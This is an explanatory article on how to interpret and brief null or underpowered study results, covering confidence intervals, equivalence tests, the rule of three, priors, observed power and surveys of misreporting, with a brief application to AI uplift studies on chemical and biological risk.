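# Explaining null and underpowered results to non-specialist decision-makers

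## What "no significant difference" means

A null result is a research finding that is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced the difference between the groups. An effect may still exist. Some studies with null results are large enough to show that any effect must be small, while others are so small that they could have missed a large one. Researchers tend to report both as "no significant difference", which officials, ministers and journalists often take to mean "no effect". One small example can illustrate the few ideas needed to tell them apart.

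### An invented trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a tool helps people finish a difficult task. They randomly split 200 people into two groups of 100, and 10 people succeed without the tool while 14 succeed with it. The risk ratio is the success rate with the tool divided by the rate without it. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where researchers usually count deaths or illnesses.) Here the ratio is 1.4, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The researchers run the standard test and report "no significant difference, P = 0.4".

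To get that P value, they assume that the tool does nothing, so that any gap comes from the luck of who landed in which group. Then they calculate how often luck would produce a gap of at least four successes per hundred, in either direction. The answer is about 0.39, or roughly four times in ten. By convention, a result counts as significant when P is 0.05 or less, and this one is well above that. This does not mean that the tool has a 40% chance of doing nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that reading first among 25 common misinterpretations. The calculation assumes that the tool does nothing, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true.

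Instead of assuming "no effect", the researchers can assume that the tool doubles the success rate and ask how often luck would then give a ratio at least as far from 2 as the one they saw. That P value is about 0.36. The data fit a ratio of 1.4 best, but they fit a doubling almost as well as they fit no effect, because 1.4 is about halfway between 1 and 2 on a ratio scale (1.4 times 1.4 is roughly 2).

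If the researchers repeat the exercise for every possible ratio and keep the ones with a P value above 0.05, they get the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.65 to 3.0. At the lower end the tool cuts successes by about a third, and at the upper end it triples them. The "95%" means that, over many studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, provided that the assumptions behind them hold. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true effect. Bayesian methods can produce a range with a stated probability of containing it, called a credible interval, but they need a further assumption about which effect sizes were plausible beforehand. Greenland and colleagues also warn that an effect isn't impossible just because it lies outside a confidence interval. Calling it "ruled out" is shorthand for saying that the data count against it at the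 stated level, if the randomisation worked and nobody chose this analysis for its result.

Power is the chance that a study of a given size reaches significance if the effect has a stated size. If 10 people succeed in the group without the tool, about 20 must succeed in the other group for the simplest standard test to give P below 0.05. Suppose the tool doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%. On average, 20 people in the group with the tool will succeed, which is about the number needed, so about half of all repeats of the trial will miss significance by chance. The trial's power to detect a doubling is 51%. The researchers would have needed about 200 people in each group to raise that to 80%.

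Power is used to plan a study, and Greenland and colleagues advise against using it to interpret a finished one. The confidence interval is a more direct guide, because a trial can have 90% power to detect an effect, give a non-significant result, and still produce data that fit that effect better than they fit no effect.

Someone has to decide whether a doubling matters, preferably before seeing the data, because the arithmetic can't settle that. The margin is the smallest effect that would change the decision. If the people in charge would restrict the tool for doubling the success rate but not for anything less, the margin is a ratio of 2. The invented trial's interval includes 2, so its result is inconclusive. The trial was also underpowered, meaning it had a low chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Two larger invented trials show how the same margin applies to other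 results.

| Succeed without the tool | Succeed with it | Risk ratio | 95% interval | P | Doubling ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 1.4 | 0.65 to 3.0 | 0.39 | No |
| 100 of 1,000 | 102 of 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.79 to 1.32 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 100 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.10 to 1.78 | 0.006 | Yes |

The trial with 102 successes also has a null result, which could be reported in exactly the same words as the small trial's, but it rules out a doubling. The trial with 140 successes has a significant result that, on this margin, would still not justify restricting the tool. Statistical significance alone therefore can't tell a decision-maker whether an effect is large enough to matter.

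### Why "negative" is the wrong word

Medical researchers have often called trials with null results "negative". In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) argue that this word wrongly implies proof of no difference, when usually the trial has only failed to find evidence of one. They cite a review of 71 trials with P values above 0.1, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also describe a trial comparing a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as the chance of a false alarm at the usual threshold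 when there is no difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Altman and Bland's best-known example concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Over about 25 years, researchers ran 24 randomised trials of such drugs injected into a vein, and only five reached significance. Yusuf, Collins, Peto and colleagues (1985), in *Intravenous and intracoronary fibrinolytic therapy in acute myocardial infarction*, pooled the 24 trials, with some 6,000 patients between them, and found that treatment cut the odds of death by 22%, with P below 0.001. (Odds are deaths divided by survivors. A fall from 10% dead to 8% is a 22% cut in the odds and a 20% cut in the risk.)

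Individually, the trials had looked contradictory, and a reader who counted the significant ones would have concluded that the drugs mostly failed. But small trials will look like this even when a drug works. If two identical trials each have 80% power, one will be significant and the other will not about one time in three, as Greenland and colleagues calculate, and five trials that each have a P value of 0.10 give 0.01 when combined by a standard formula. The streptokinase trials had much less than 80% power. The largest in the 1985 overview had 747 patients. In 1988, the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group's *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* reported on 17,187 patients. Within five weeks, 9.2% of those on streptokinase had died of vascular causes, against 12.0% of those on a placebo infusion. With those death rates, a trial of 747 patients would have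 had a little under one chance in four of reaching significance.

The confusion delayed the use of an effective treatment. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman, Jimenez-Silva and colleagues, 1992) pooled the trials in the order in which they finished. The pooled benefit was already significant in 1973, after eight trials and 2,432 patients, with an odds ratio of 0.74 and an interval from 0.59 to 0.92. The next 25 trials did little except narrow the interval. Doctors did not widely recommend the treatment until the late 1980s, according to the dates in *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995). Altman and Bland blame the delay on the fact that most of the individual trials were non-significant.

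That history is somewhat simplified. In the preprint *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, Boesen and Gluud (2024) re-examined the early trials and judged them too different from one another, and too prone to bias, to pool safely. Some compared streptokinase with placebo, others with glucose or another drug. Boesen and Gluud think the very large trials of the 1980s were justified. Pooling small trials can also suggest a benefit that a larger trial doesn't confirm. Egger and Davey Smith describe this happening with magnesium for heart attacks. By 1990, seven small trials together showed a substantial fall in deaths, but a very large trial later failed to confirm it. So doctors had some reason to hesitate over streptokinase in 1975, but they had no evidence that it didn't work. The nineteen non-significant trials did not show that, whatever one thinks of the pooled figure.

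### Two opposite errors

Altman and Bland warned against reading a null result as proof of no effect. Tarnow-Mordi and Healy (1999) put the distinction in the title of a paper, *Distinguishing between "no evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect"*. Alderson (2004) reused Altman and Bland's title for a *BMJ* editorial because researchers were still ignoring the warning.

The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to assume that every study with a null result was too small to detect the effect. Often that is true, but anyone can check by looking at where the interval ends. In the invented trial with 1,000 people in each group, it ends at a ratio of 1.32, so the trial's size can't explain its failure to find a doubling or any other effect above that ratio. No study can shrink its interval to a single point, so someone determined to believe in an effect can always propose one too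 small for the study to rule out. Setting a margin in advance prevents this. An interval that includes "no effect" can also be more precise than one that excludes it. Greenland and colleagues compare an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10, which includes zero but is less than half as wide.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticised a trial of adenoid removal to prevent ear infections whose researchers had concluded that the operation is not effective. The confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18%. But the researchers had set out to find a reduction of 25%, which the interval does seem to exclude. By that margin they had an answer, and calling the trial underpowered would be a poor reply. A family that would accept the operation for an 18% reduction still does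 not know whether to have it. The disagreement is about which margin to use, and more statistics on the same data would not resolve it.

### Who decides, and about what

The people who act on such results are mostly not researchers. They are ministers deciding whether to regulate, legislators writing thresholds into law, officials who advise and enforce, and company boards approving products for release. Even people with advanced training often misread statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread among them. Decision-makers also have to weigh one possible harm against another, and "not significant" doesn't help them do that. A restriction that would be excessive for a tool that raises success by a tenth might be justified for one that triples it. For the invented trial,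 it is more useful to say that the tool could plausibly have cut successes by a third, made no difference or tripled them. A minister can then at least ask how much harm would follow from being wrong at either end, or what a larger trial would cost.

Which error is worse depends on the question. Altman and Bland observe that it is usually reasonable to wait for positive evidence before adopting a new medicine, but they doubt that a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing about a possible danger to the public.

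Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises questions of the second sort, such as whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help people build biological weapons. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance from using an AI model, compared with using other resources such as the internet. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that some organisations use "uplift" for any gain in human performance and others for gains by people who mean harm. It avoids the word as a main label because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, which is a fair objection, since the interval in an uplift study may well include a loss.

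Many of these studies are small. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants. Null results can have other causes too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, notes that people in the group without AI may encounter it anyway, through search engines or by using a chatbot after hours. If the model does help, this exposure tends to pull the risk ratio towards 1, and recruiting more people does not fix this. The standard asks researchers to state clearly what an experiment did and did not have the power to show.

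*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in rich detail how a model changes people's work, and that seeking statistical power makes no sense for them, partly because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The objection to a single yes-or-no inference is sound, but it applies more to the significance test than to the interval. A board deciding whether to release a model can use a description of how people worked with it, but will also want to know how large the help might have been.

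## Telling a small effect from an uninformative study

A board can estimate how much the tool might have helped using only the number of successes and the number of people in each group. There are several methods for this, each of which addresses a slightly different question and has a weakness that anyone briefing a minister should know about. The examples here reuse the invented trials and the same margin, a doubling, but in the large trial with a null result, 104 people now succeed with the tool instead of 102.

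### Calculating the interval

A halving and a doubling are equally large changes in opposite directions, yet 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. Statisticians get round this by working with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio. On that scale no difference is 0, a doubling is 0.69 and a halving is −0.69. Chance also scatters the logarithm roughly evenly around its true value, in the familiar bell shape, whereas it scatters the ratio itself lopsidedly. If *a* of *n₁* people succeed with the tool and *b* of *n₀* succeed without it, the 95% interval for the logarithm is:

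ln(risk ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n₁* + 1/*b* − 1/*n₀*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. It is multiplied by 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. With 14 successes out of 100 against 10 out of 100, the ratio is 1.4, its logarithm is 0.336, and the standard error is √(0.071 − 0.01 + 0.1 − 0.01), or 0.389. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.763, so the interval runs from −0.426 to 1.099. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 3.0.

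| Successes without and with the tool | Risk ratio | Logarithm | Standard error | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 of 100 | 1.40 | 0.336 | 0.389 | 0.65 to 3.0 | Inconclusive |
| 100 and 104 of 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.80 to 1.35 | Null, doubling ruled out |
| 100 and 140 of 1,000 | 1.40 | 0.336 | 0.123 | 1.10 to 1.78 | Significant, doubling ruled out |

The small trial and the trial with 140 successes have the same risk ratio, but the second trial has ten times as many people. This makes its interval about three times narrower (the square root of ten) on the log scale, which alone changes the result from inconclusive to statistically significant but below the margin.

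The formula also shows that the width of the interval depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. If 10 of 10,000 people succeed without the tool and 14 of 10,000 with it, the interval runs from 0.62 to 3.15, slightly wider than in the trial with 100 people per group. Because few people succeed at a very hard task, even a large study of one can give a decision-maker very little information about the ratio.

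The argument for confidence intervals is that they show which effects remain possible, in units people can argue about. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, suspect that an imperfectly understood interval is more useful and less dangerous than an imperfectly understood P value, though they admit they can't demonstrate this. The main objection is that an interval often doesn't settle whether the effect is large enough to matter. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, point out that intervals typically include both effects that matter and effects that don't. The other methods are mostly attempts to get more information from such results.

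### Testing against the margin

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no effect. An equivalence test checks whether they contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a tool makes no important difference. They need enough data to show it, and a study that is too small fails to support the claim. Hoenig and Heisey think researchers start from the no-effect assumption largely out of habit. They argue that in public health and regulation, it is often more important to guard against wrongly concluding that there is no difference than against wrongly concluding that there is one.

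The usual procedure is called "two one-sided tests". *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains it for psychologists, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains it for the life sciences. The researchers fix a lower and an upper bound, here a halving and a doubling. They then assume that the true ratio is 2 and calculate how often chance would give a result at least as low as theirs. In the small trial, the logarithm of the observed ratio is 0.92 standard errors below the logarithm of 2, and chance would give a result at least that low 18% of the time. Next they assume that the true ratio is 0.5. The result is 2.65 standard errors above that on the same scale, and chance would give a result at least that high 0.4% of the time. They may declare equivalence only if both figures are below 5%. The small trial fails because it counts against a halving but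 not against a doubling.

Both large trials pass, with a P value against a doubling of less than one in a million in the trial with 104 successes and 0.002 in the trial with 140. The trial with 140 successes is thus both "significantly different" from no effect and "equivalent" to it. These findings are consistent, because the tool probably helps but probably does not double success, but the terms can easily mislead anyone outside the field. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes an even odder case, in which a trial shows that a treatment is worse than the existing one and also, technically, "non-inferior". Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, therefore want researchers to name the bounds every time. "Less than a doubling" is more informative to a minister than "equivalent".

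Researchers can get the same result by checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between the bounds. They use a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% error at one end. The overall error rate stays at 5%, since the true ratio can't be both below a half and above two. The small trial's 90% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.66, past the upper bound of two. Using a 95% interval makes the check a little stricter.

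Often only one direction matters. A surgeon who wants to replace an operation with a simpler one needs to know that the simpler one isn't much worse, but doesn't need to rule out that it's better. A non-inferiority test therefore keeps one bound and drops the other. For a tool that might help people do something dangerous, the test keeps the upper bound, and the small trial with its P value of 0.18 fails it. If the tool had no effect and one person in ten succeeded with or without it, a trial with 100 people per group would have only about an even chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 230 people per group. Narrower margins require far more people. Lakens calculates that in studies that measure scores, ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 70 people per group, while a tenth of a standard deviation takes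 1,713.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could always choose one wide enough to pass the test. Someone who had already seen the small trial's 90% interval could set the margin at a ratio of 3 and declare equivalence, and the 5% error rate would then mean nothing. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) considers researchers who have their data but no suitable margin, and notes that a lack of foresight is only one way this can happen. They can at least publish the interval. Calculating it doesn't require a margin, so readers can apply their own afterwards, based on the size of effect they think matters.

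The main objection to these tests is that there may be no good basis for choosing the margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* acknowledges that what counts as an important difference varies between patients and clinicians, and may be smaller than the margin the trial's designers chose. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive reason to prefer any particular margin and used a tenth of a standard deviation. Lakens suggests that psychologists who lack a theoretical or practical reason for a margin should use the smallest effect that their resources let them study. That is reasonable for deciding whether an effect is worth another experiment, but it is backwards for a decision about safety, because a smaller budget makes a larger harm count as negligible. Under his rule, the small trial would have a margin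 of about 3.5 and would pass, even though a doubling is still well inside its interval.

Small changes that each pass a test can also add up to a large change that nobody approved. Harms and Lakens describe this worry in medicine, where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the one it replaces and still pass, though they cite work suggesting that this is not a major problem in practice, at least on average. Changes to tools can add up in the same way. If three successive versions each raise success by 30% over the previous one, together they more than double it, even though a test of each version against the previous one could rule out a doubling every time.

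### When nobody succeeds

The interval formula can't be used when a group has no successes, because it would require dividing by zero. This is common with difficult tasks. If 30 people try a task and all fail, their success rate is 0%, but that doesn't mean the task is impossible.

To find out how high the true rate could be, call it *p*. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* people working independently all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a complete run of failures is unlikely. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

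(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 people this gives 9.5%. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. For 30 people that is 10%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand named this the "rule of three" in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

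The rule is useful because anyone can apply it in a meeting. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call one of these operations "the method of choice" based on a single series. They also noted that the higher upper limit from a smaller series does not mean the true risk is higher.

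For very small groups, the shortcut gives too high a limit: 38% for eight people, when the exact answer is 31%. Browne's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* proposes 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more people. Software may print a higher figure. GraphPad explains in *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* that its program leaves 2.5% at the upper end, as it would for an ordinary two-sided interval, even though the rate can't be below zero. For 0 of 30 that gives 11.6%, which is actually a 97.5% limit.

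The rule assumes that attempts are independent, so five people who each try six times do not count as 30 independent attempts. It also gives an upper limit for one success rate, not a direct comparison of two. If 0 of 30 people succeed with a tool and 0 of 30 succeed without it, either true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%, and the ratio between them could be almost anything. A decision-maker still learns that the tool is unlikely to have raised the success rate by much more than 10 percentage points, which may or may not be enough to settle the matter.

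In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) raise the deeper objection that the rule of three leaves out what people already know. One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples is a dye that radiologists inject to make organs show up on scans. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from the judgement that the new dye probably resembles the old, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

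They also show that a cautious figure can stop being cautious when it is used in another calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that limit as the rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%, nearly three times as high. An upper limit is therefore reasonable to report to a minister but a poor input to a risk model. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level intended for each.

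### Comparing two hypotheses

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron want researchers to ask which of two specific claims the data support better, such as "the tool does nothing" and "the tool doubles success". Under each claim, the possible results form a bell curve. The likelihood ratio is the height of one curve at the observed result divided by the height of the other. Their formula is equivalent to squaring the result's distance from each claim, measured in standard errors, then halving the difference between the squares and raising e to that power. The small trial's result is 0.865 standard errors from no effect and 0.917 from a doubling. Half the difference between the squares is 0.046, so the likelihood ratio is 1.05 in favour of no effect.

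The small trial therefore gives little evidence for either claim over the other. For the trial with 104 successes, the ratio in favour of no effect is above 100,000. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron cite guidelines that treat a ratio of 10 as strong evidence and 100 as decisive. Unlike a significance test, this method can find positive support for "no effect". It can also show that a non-significant result supports an effect. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron give the example of a trial of surgery on unborn children with a hole in the diaphragm. The survival ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.63, so the result was not significant. But the researchers had planned for a ratio of 1.36, and the data supported that effect five times as strongly as no effect, so "no significant difference" would be a very poor summary of the trial.

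The likelihood ratio depends heavily on which effect is compared with no effect. In a trial of a monitoring device for heart failure, the rate of deaths and other bad outcomes with the device was 0.88 times the rate without it. The researchers had planned for 0.70, and the data favoured no effect over that planned effect by 9.6 to 1. If they had planned for 0.79, as researchers did in a cancer trial with a very similar result, the same data would have slightly favoured the device. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron accept that researchers have a motive to be optimistic, because hoping for a large effect justifies a small, affordable trial. When the trial then finds a modest benefit, the comparison with that large effect makes "no effect" look well supported.

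A worse problem appears when neither claim is right. In the trial with 140 successes, the data support a ratio of 1.4 about 42 times as strongly as no effect and 67 times as strongly as a doubling, so they count strongly against both claims. But the likelihood ratio between no effect and a doubling is only 1.6, and a reader who saw that number alone would think the trial uninformative. To avoid this mistake, readers can look at the whole interval as well, as Perneger and Gayet-Ageron recommend.

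Bayes factors reduce the problem by comparing "no effect" with a range of possible effects instead of a single one. Harms and Lakens work through an invented trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients, in which the two groups differed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale (P = 0.10). Equivalence tests clearly showed that any effect was smaller than 9 points, the size at which patients say they feel slightly better. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by only 2.95 to 1, which by convention is barely worth mentioning. It compared no effect with a range centred on the results of earlier trials of another psychological treatment, and that range included small effects. Both results can be correct, because the same data can clearly show that any effect is too small to matter while providing hardly any evidence on whether there is one.

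### Adding a prior

Most officials want to know the probability that the tool more than doubles success, but none of the results so far gives it. To calculate it, someone has to state how plausible different effects were before the trial, which statisticians call the prior. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the probabilities that a person with that prior should hold after the trial.

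If the prior and the trial result are both bell-shaped curves on the log scale, the combined estimate is a weighted average of the two. Suppose a sceptical prior is centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.35, which means being 95% sure that the true ratio lies between a half and 2. Each weight is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, using the standard error for the trial. This gives 8.2 for the prior and 6.6 for the small trial. The combined estimate is 0.150, compared with 0.336 from the trial alone. That is a ratio of 1.16, and the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.26. The probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is then about 2%.

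With a flat prior, every value of the logarithm is equally plausible beforehand, so the data alone determine the posterior. The probability of more than a doubling is then 18%. This equals the P value from the one-sided test against a doubling, but here it is the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is how people usually misread P values.

| Prior | Chance of more than a doubling before the trial | After 10 and 14 of 100 | After 100 and 104 of 1,000 | After 100 and 140 of 1,000 |
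|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Undefined | 18% | Below 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Centred on no effect, standard deviation 0.7 | 16% | 10% | Below 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Centred on no effect, standard deviation 0.35 | 2.4% | 1.9% | Below 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Centred on a ratio of 1.5, standard deviation 0.35 | 21% | 11% | Below 0.001% | 0.1% |

For a briefing, the most important comparison in this table is between the sceptic's probability of a doubling before the trial (2.4%) and after it (1.9%), which barely differ. An official who reads "there is a 2% chance that the tool more than doubles success" will assume that the trial showed this, when the sceptic thought a doubling nearly as unlikely before anyone took part. A government that would act on a 5% chance of a doubling would act under the flat prior but not under the sceptic's, so its policy would depend on a choice of prior made, perhaps, by an analyst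 the minister has never met.

A briefing that gives a posterior probability should therefore also give the probability before the trial, and the posterior under at least one other prior that a worried person would accept. Harms and Lakens likewise advise trying different priors when there are few data. If the posteriors are close, as they are for both large trials, the choice of prior hardly matters. If they range from 2% to 18%, the briefing should report the whole range as the finding, because a single number would hide how little the trial contributed.

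Neither of the two extreme priors is neutral. The flat one treats a ratio between 5 and 10 as just as plausible as one between 1 and 2, which few people would believe of any tool. Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly uninformative priors can disagree badly when there are no successes. With 0 successes out of 10, the upper limit can be anything from nearly zero to 24%, depending on which prior the analyst picks. A sceptical prior makes sense for a new drug when most similar drugs have failed, but it needs a separate argument for a tool designed to help with the kind of task being studied.

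Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that they address the question decision-makers ask and use earlier knowledge openly. The main objection is that the result depends partly on the choice of prior. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron therefore prefer the likelihood ratio, which people with different priors can agree on. Each person can then multiply their own prior odds by it. With a likelihood ratio of 100 for "no effect" against the planned effect, someone who gave "no effect" a 50% chance beforehand would now give it 99%, and someone who gave it 10% would now give it 92%. The small trial's ratio of 1.05 would barely change anyone's estimate.

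### Power calculated from the result

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power. Whether this makes sense depends on the effect they assume. Many assume that the true effect equals the one they just observed, then calculate how often a study of the same size would reach significance. Hoenig and Heisey call this "observed power" and found that some widely used statistical software printed it automatically and that some journals asked for it.

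Observed power is only the P value in another form. Both depend solely on how many standard errors the result lies from zero, so each determines the other. Any simple two-sided test with a P value of 0.39 has an observed power of about 14%, whether the study had 20 people or 20,000. At P = 0.05, observed power is about 50%, and it falls as P rises. Null results therefore generally have low observed power, so nobody can use it to tell studies that were too small from studies that found a small effect.

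Observed power can even rank the two trials in the wrong order. The small trial has an observed power of 14%, while the trial with 104 successes has only 6% because its result is closer to no effect. An official told that the second trial "had only 6% power" would naturally dismiss it, even though it ruled out a doubling. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox". People who use observed power treat a higher value as stronger support for no effect, but higher observed power goes with a lower P value, which is weaker support for no effect.

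Power for a stated effect differs from observed power because someone chooses the effect for its importance rather than taking it from the data. The small trial had 51% power to detect a doubling from a base of 10%, and the trials with 1,000 people per group had practically 100%. Those figures do describe what the studies could find. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) says that the many warnings against observed power often explain their main reason poorly. It also cites Giner-Sorolla and colleagues (2024), who caution against extending those criticisms to every power calculation made after the data are in. University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS*, a guide to statistical errors, acknowledges that some retrospective calculations can help in planning the next study.

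Greenland and colleagues warned that even power for a stated effect is a poor guide to a finished study. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, a study with 97% power to detect an effect of 4 gives a null result, but its 95% interval, from −0.01 to 4.01, still includes 4. Reasoning from power to a small effect also applies only to null results. It can't be used for the trial with 140 successes, whose result is significant even though it rules out a doubling. This problem grows with precision, because a more precise study is more likely to find a small effect significant. Harms and Lakens note that equivalence tests have replaced this approach. In a briefing, power is now useful only for explaining why a study was inconclusive.

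## How often researchers misreport their own null results

Researchers could run any of these calculations on their own null results before an official reads them. Most instead write "no effect" or "no significant difference". Tomek and colleagues call "no effect" one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. Since the 1970s, other researchers have counted how often it happens in published papers. Their estimates range from 6% to 84%, largely because they counted different things.

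### Trials too small to find an effect

The review of 71 trials that Altman and Bland cited is *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, by Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978). They selected the 71 trials with null results, all from between 1960 and 1977, from a set of 300 two-group trials in 20 journals. They checked whether each trial had at least a 90% chance of detecting a given improvement. Sixty-seven of the 71 did not have that chance of detecting a 25% improvement, and 50 did not have it even for a 50% improvement.

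They also calculated a 90% confidence interval for each trial, and these results were less discouraging. Only 34 of the intervals included a 50% improvement, and the other 37 ruled it out. At least 16 trials therefore looked too small based on their power, but their data still counted against a 50% improvement. More of the intervals, 57, included a 25% improvement. Freiman and colleagues concluded that many treatments labelled "no different from control" had never had a fair test.

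Other researchers cited the review more than 700 times over the next 16 years, but trials did not clearly get bigger. Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, searched three leading journals for 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990 and found 102 trials with null results. Of the 70 with a simple two-group design, 36% had at least 80% power to detect a 50% difference and 16% had that much power to detect a 25% difference, with no consistent improvement over the years. Only 20 of the 102 reports included any statement about whether the observed difference mattered to patients. Moher and colleagues add that even 25% may be a very large effect to hope for, in which case even fewer of the trials had enough power to detect a realistic effect.

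### What the authors wrote

A small trial does no harm if its authors say plainly that it settled nothing, so later surveys examined how results were worded. Alderson and Chalmers read 1,212 abstracts from 2001 and 2002 for their *Survey of claims of no effect in Abstracts of Cochrane reviews* (2003). (Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question.) The two researchers found that 21.3% of the abstracts claimed "no difference" or "no effect" without any qualification about statistical or clinical significance.

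Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of 'no difference' or 'no effect'*, repeated the exercise on reviews from 2017. After excluding abstracts that claimed a benefit or a harm, or had no relevant data, they had 460 from Cochrane and 218 from elsewhere. The rates were 7.8% for Cochrane and 6.0% for the others. Some of the fall since 2002 probably reflects more careful writing, but Marson Smith and colleagues think part of it may be because they took more steps against bias than the first survey did. They counted only two phrases, but they also collected 71 examples of other wording, such as "does not affect" and "no more common", that most of a panel of six experienced colleagues judged unacceptable.

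The measured rate of misreporting depends heavily on which phrases are counted. Gates and Ealing (2019), in *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials*, surveyed 94 trial reports from four leading journals, containing 120 comparisons between treatments. Marson Smith and colleagues put the number of "no difference" or "no effect" claims among these comparisons at 9 (7.5%). Gates and Ealing counted conclusions that the treatment had no benefit, and found 65 (54%). The wider rule seems better, since "the drug has no benefit" is as definite a claim as "the drug has no effect". Only three of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions, although 79 printed both a P value and a confidence interval.

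In 2016, between the two Cochrane surveys, the American Statistical Association published a much-cited statement on how to interpret P values. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined whether researchers had done any better since. They took 50 trials with a null result for the primary outcome (the one the researchers had named in advance as most important), and two of the reviewers independently sorted each abstract's conclusion into one of four categories. In 28 abstracts, the trial authors concluded that the treatments did not differ. In 19, they reported only that the difference was not significant, which is true but tells a reader very little. In two, they favoured one treatment, and in one, they acknowledged that the result was uncertain.

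One of their examples is a trial that compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with chest pain. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise 16.6 seconds longer than those who had the placebo, with an interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside that interval. They nevertheless concluded in their abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than the placebo did.

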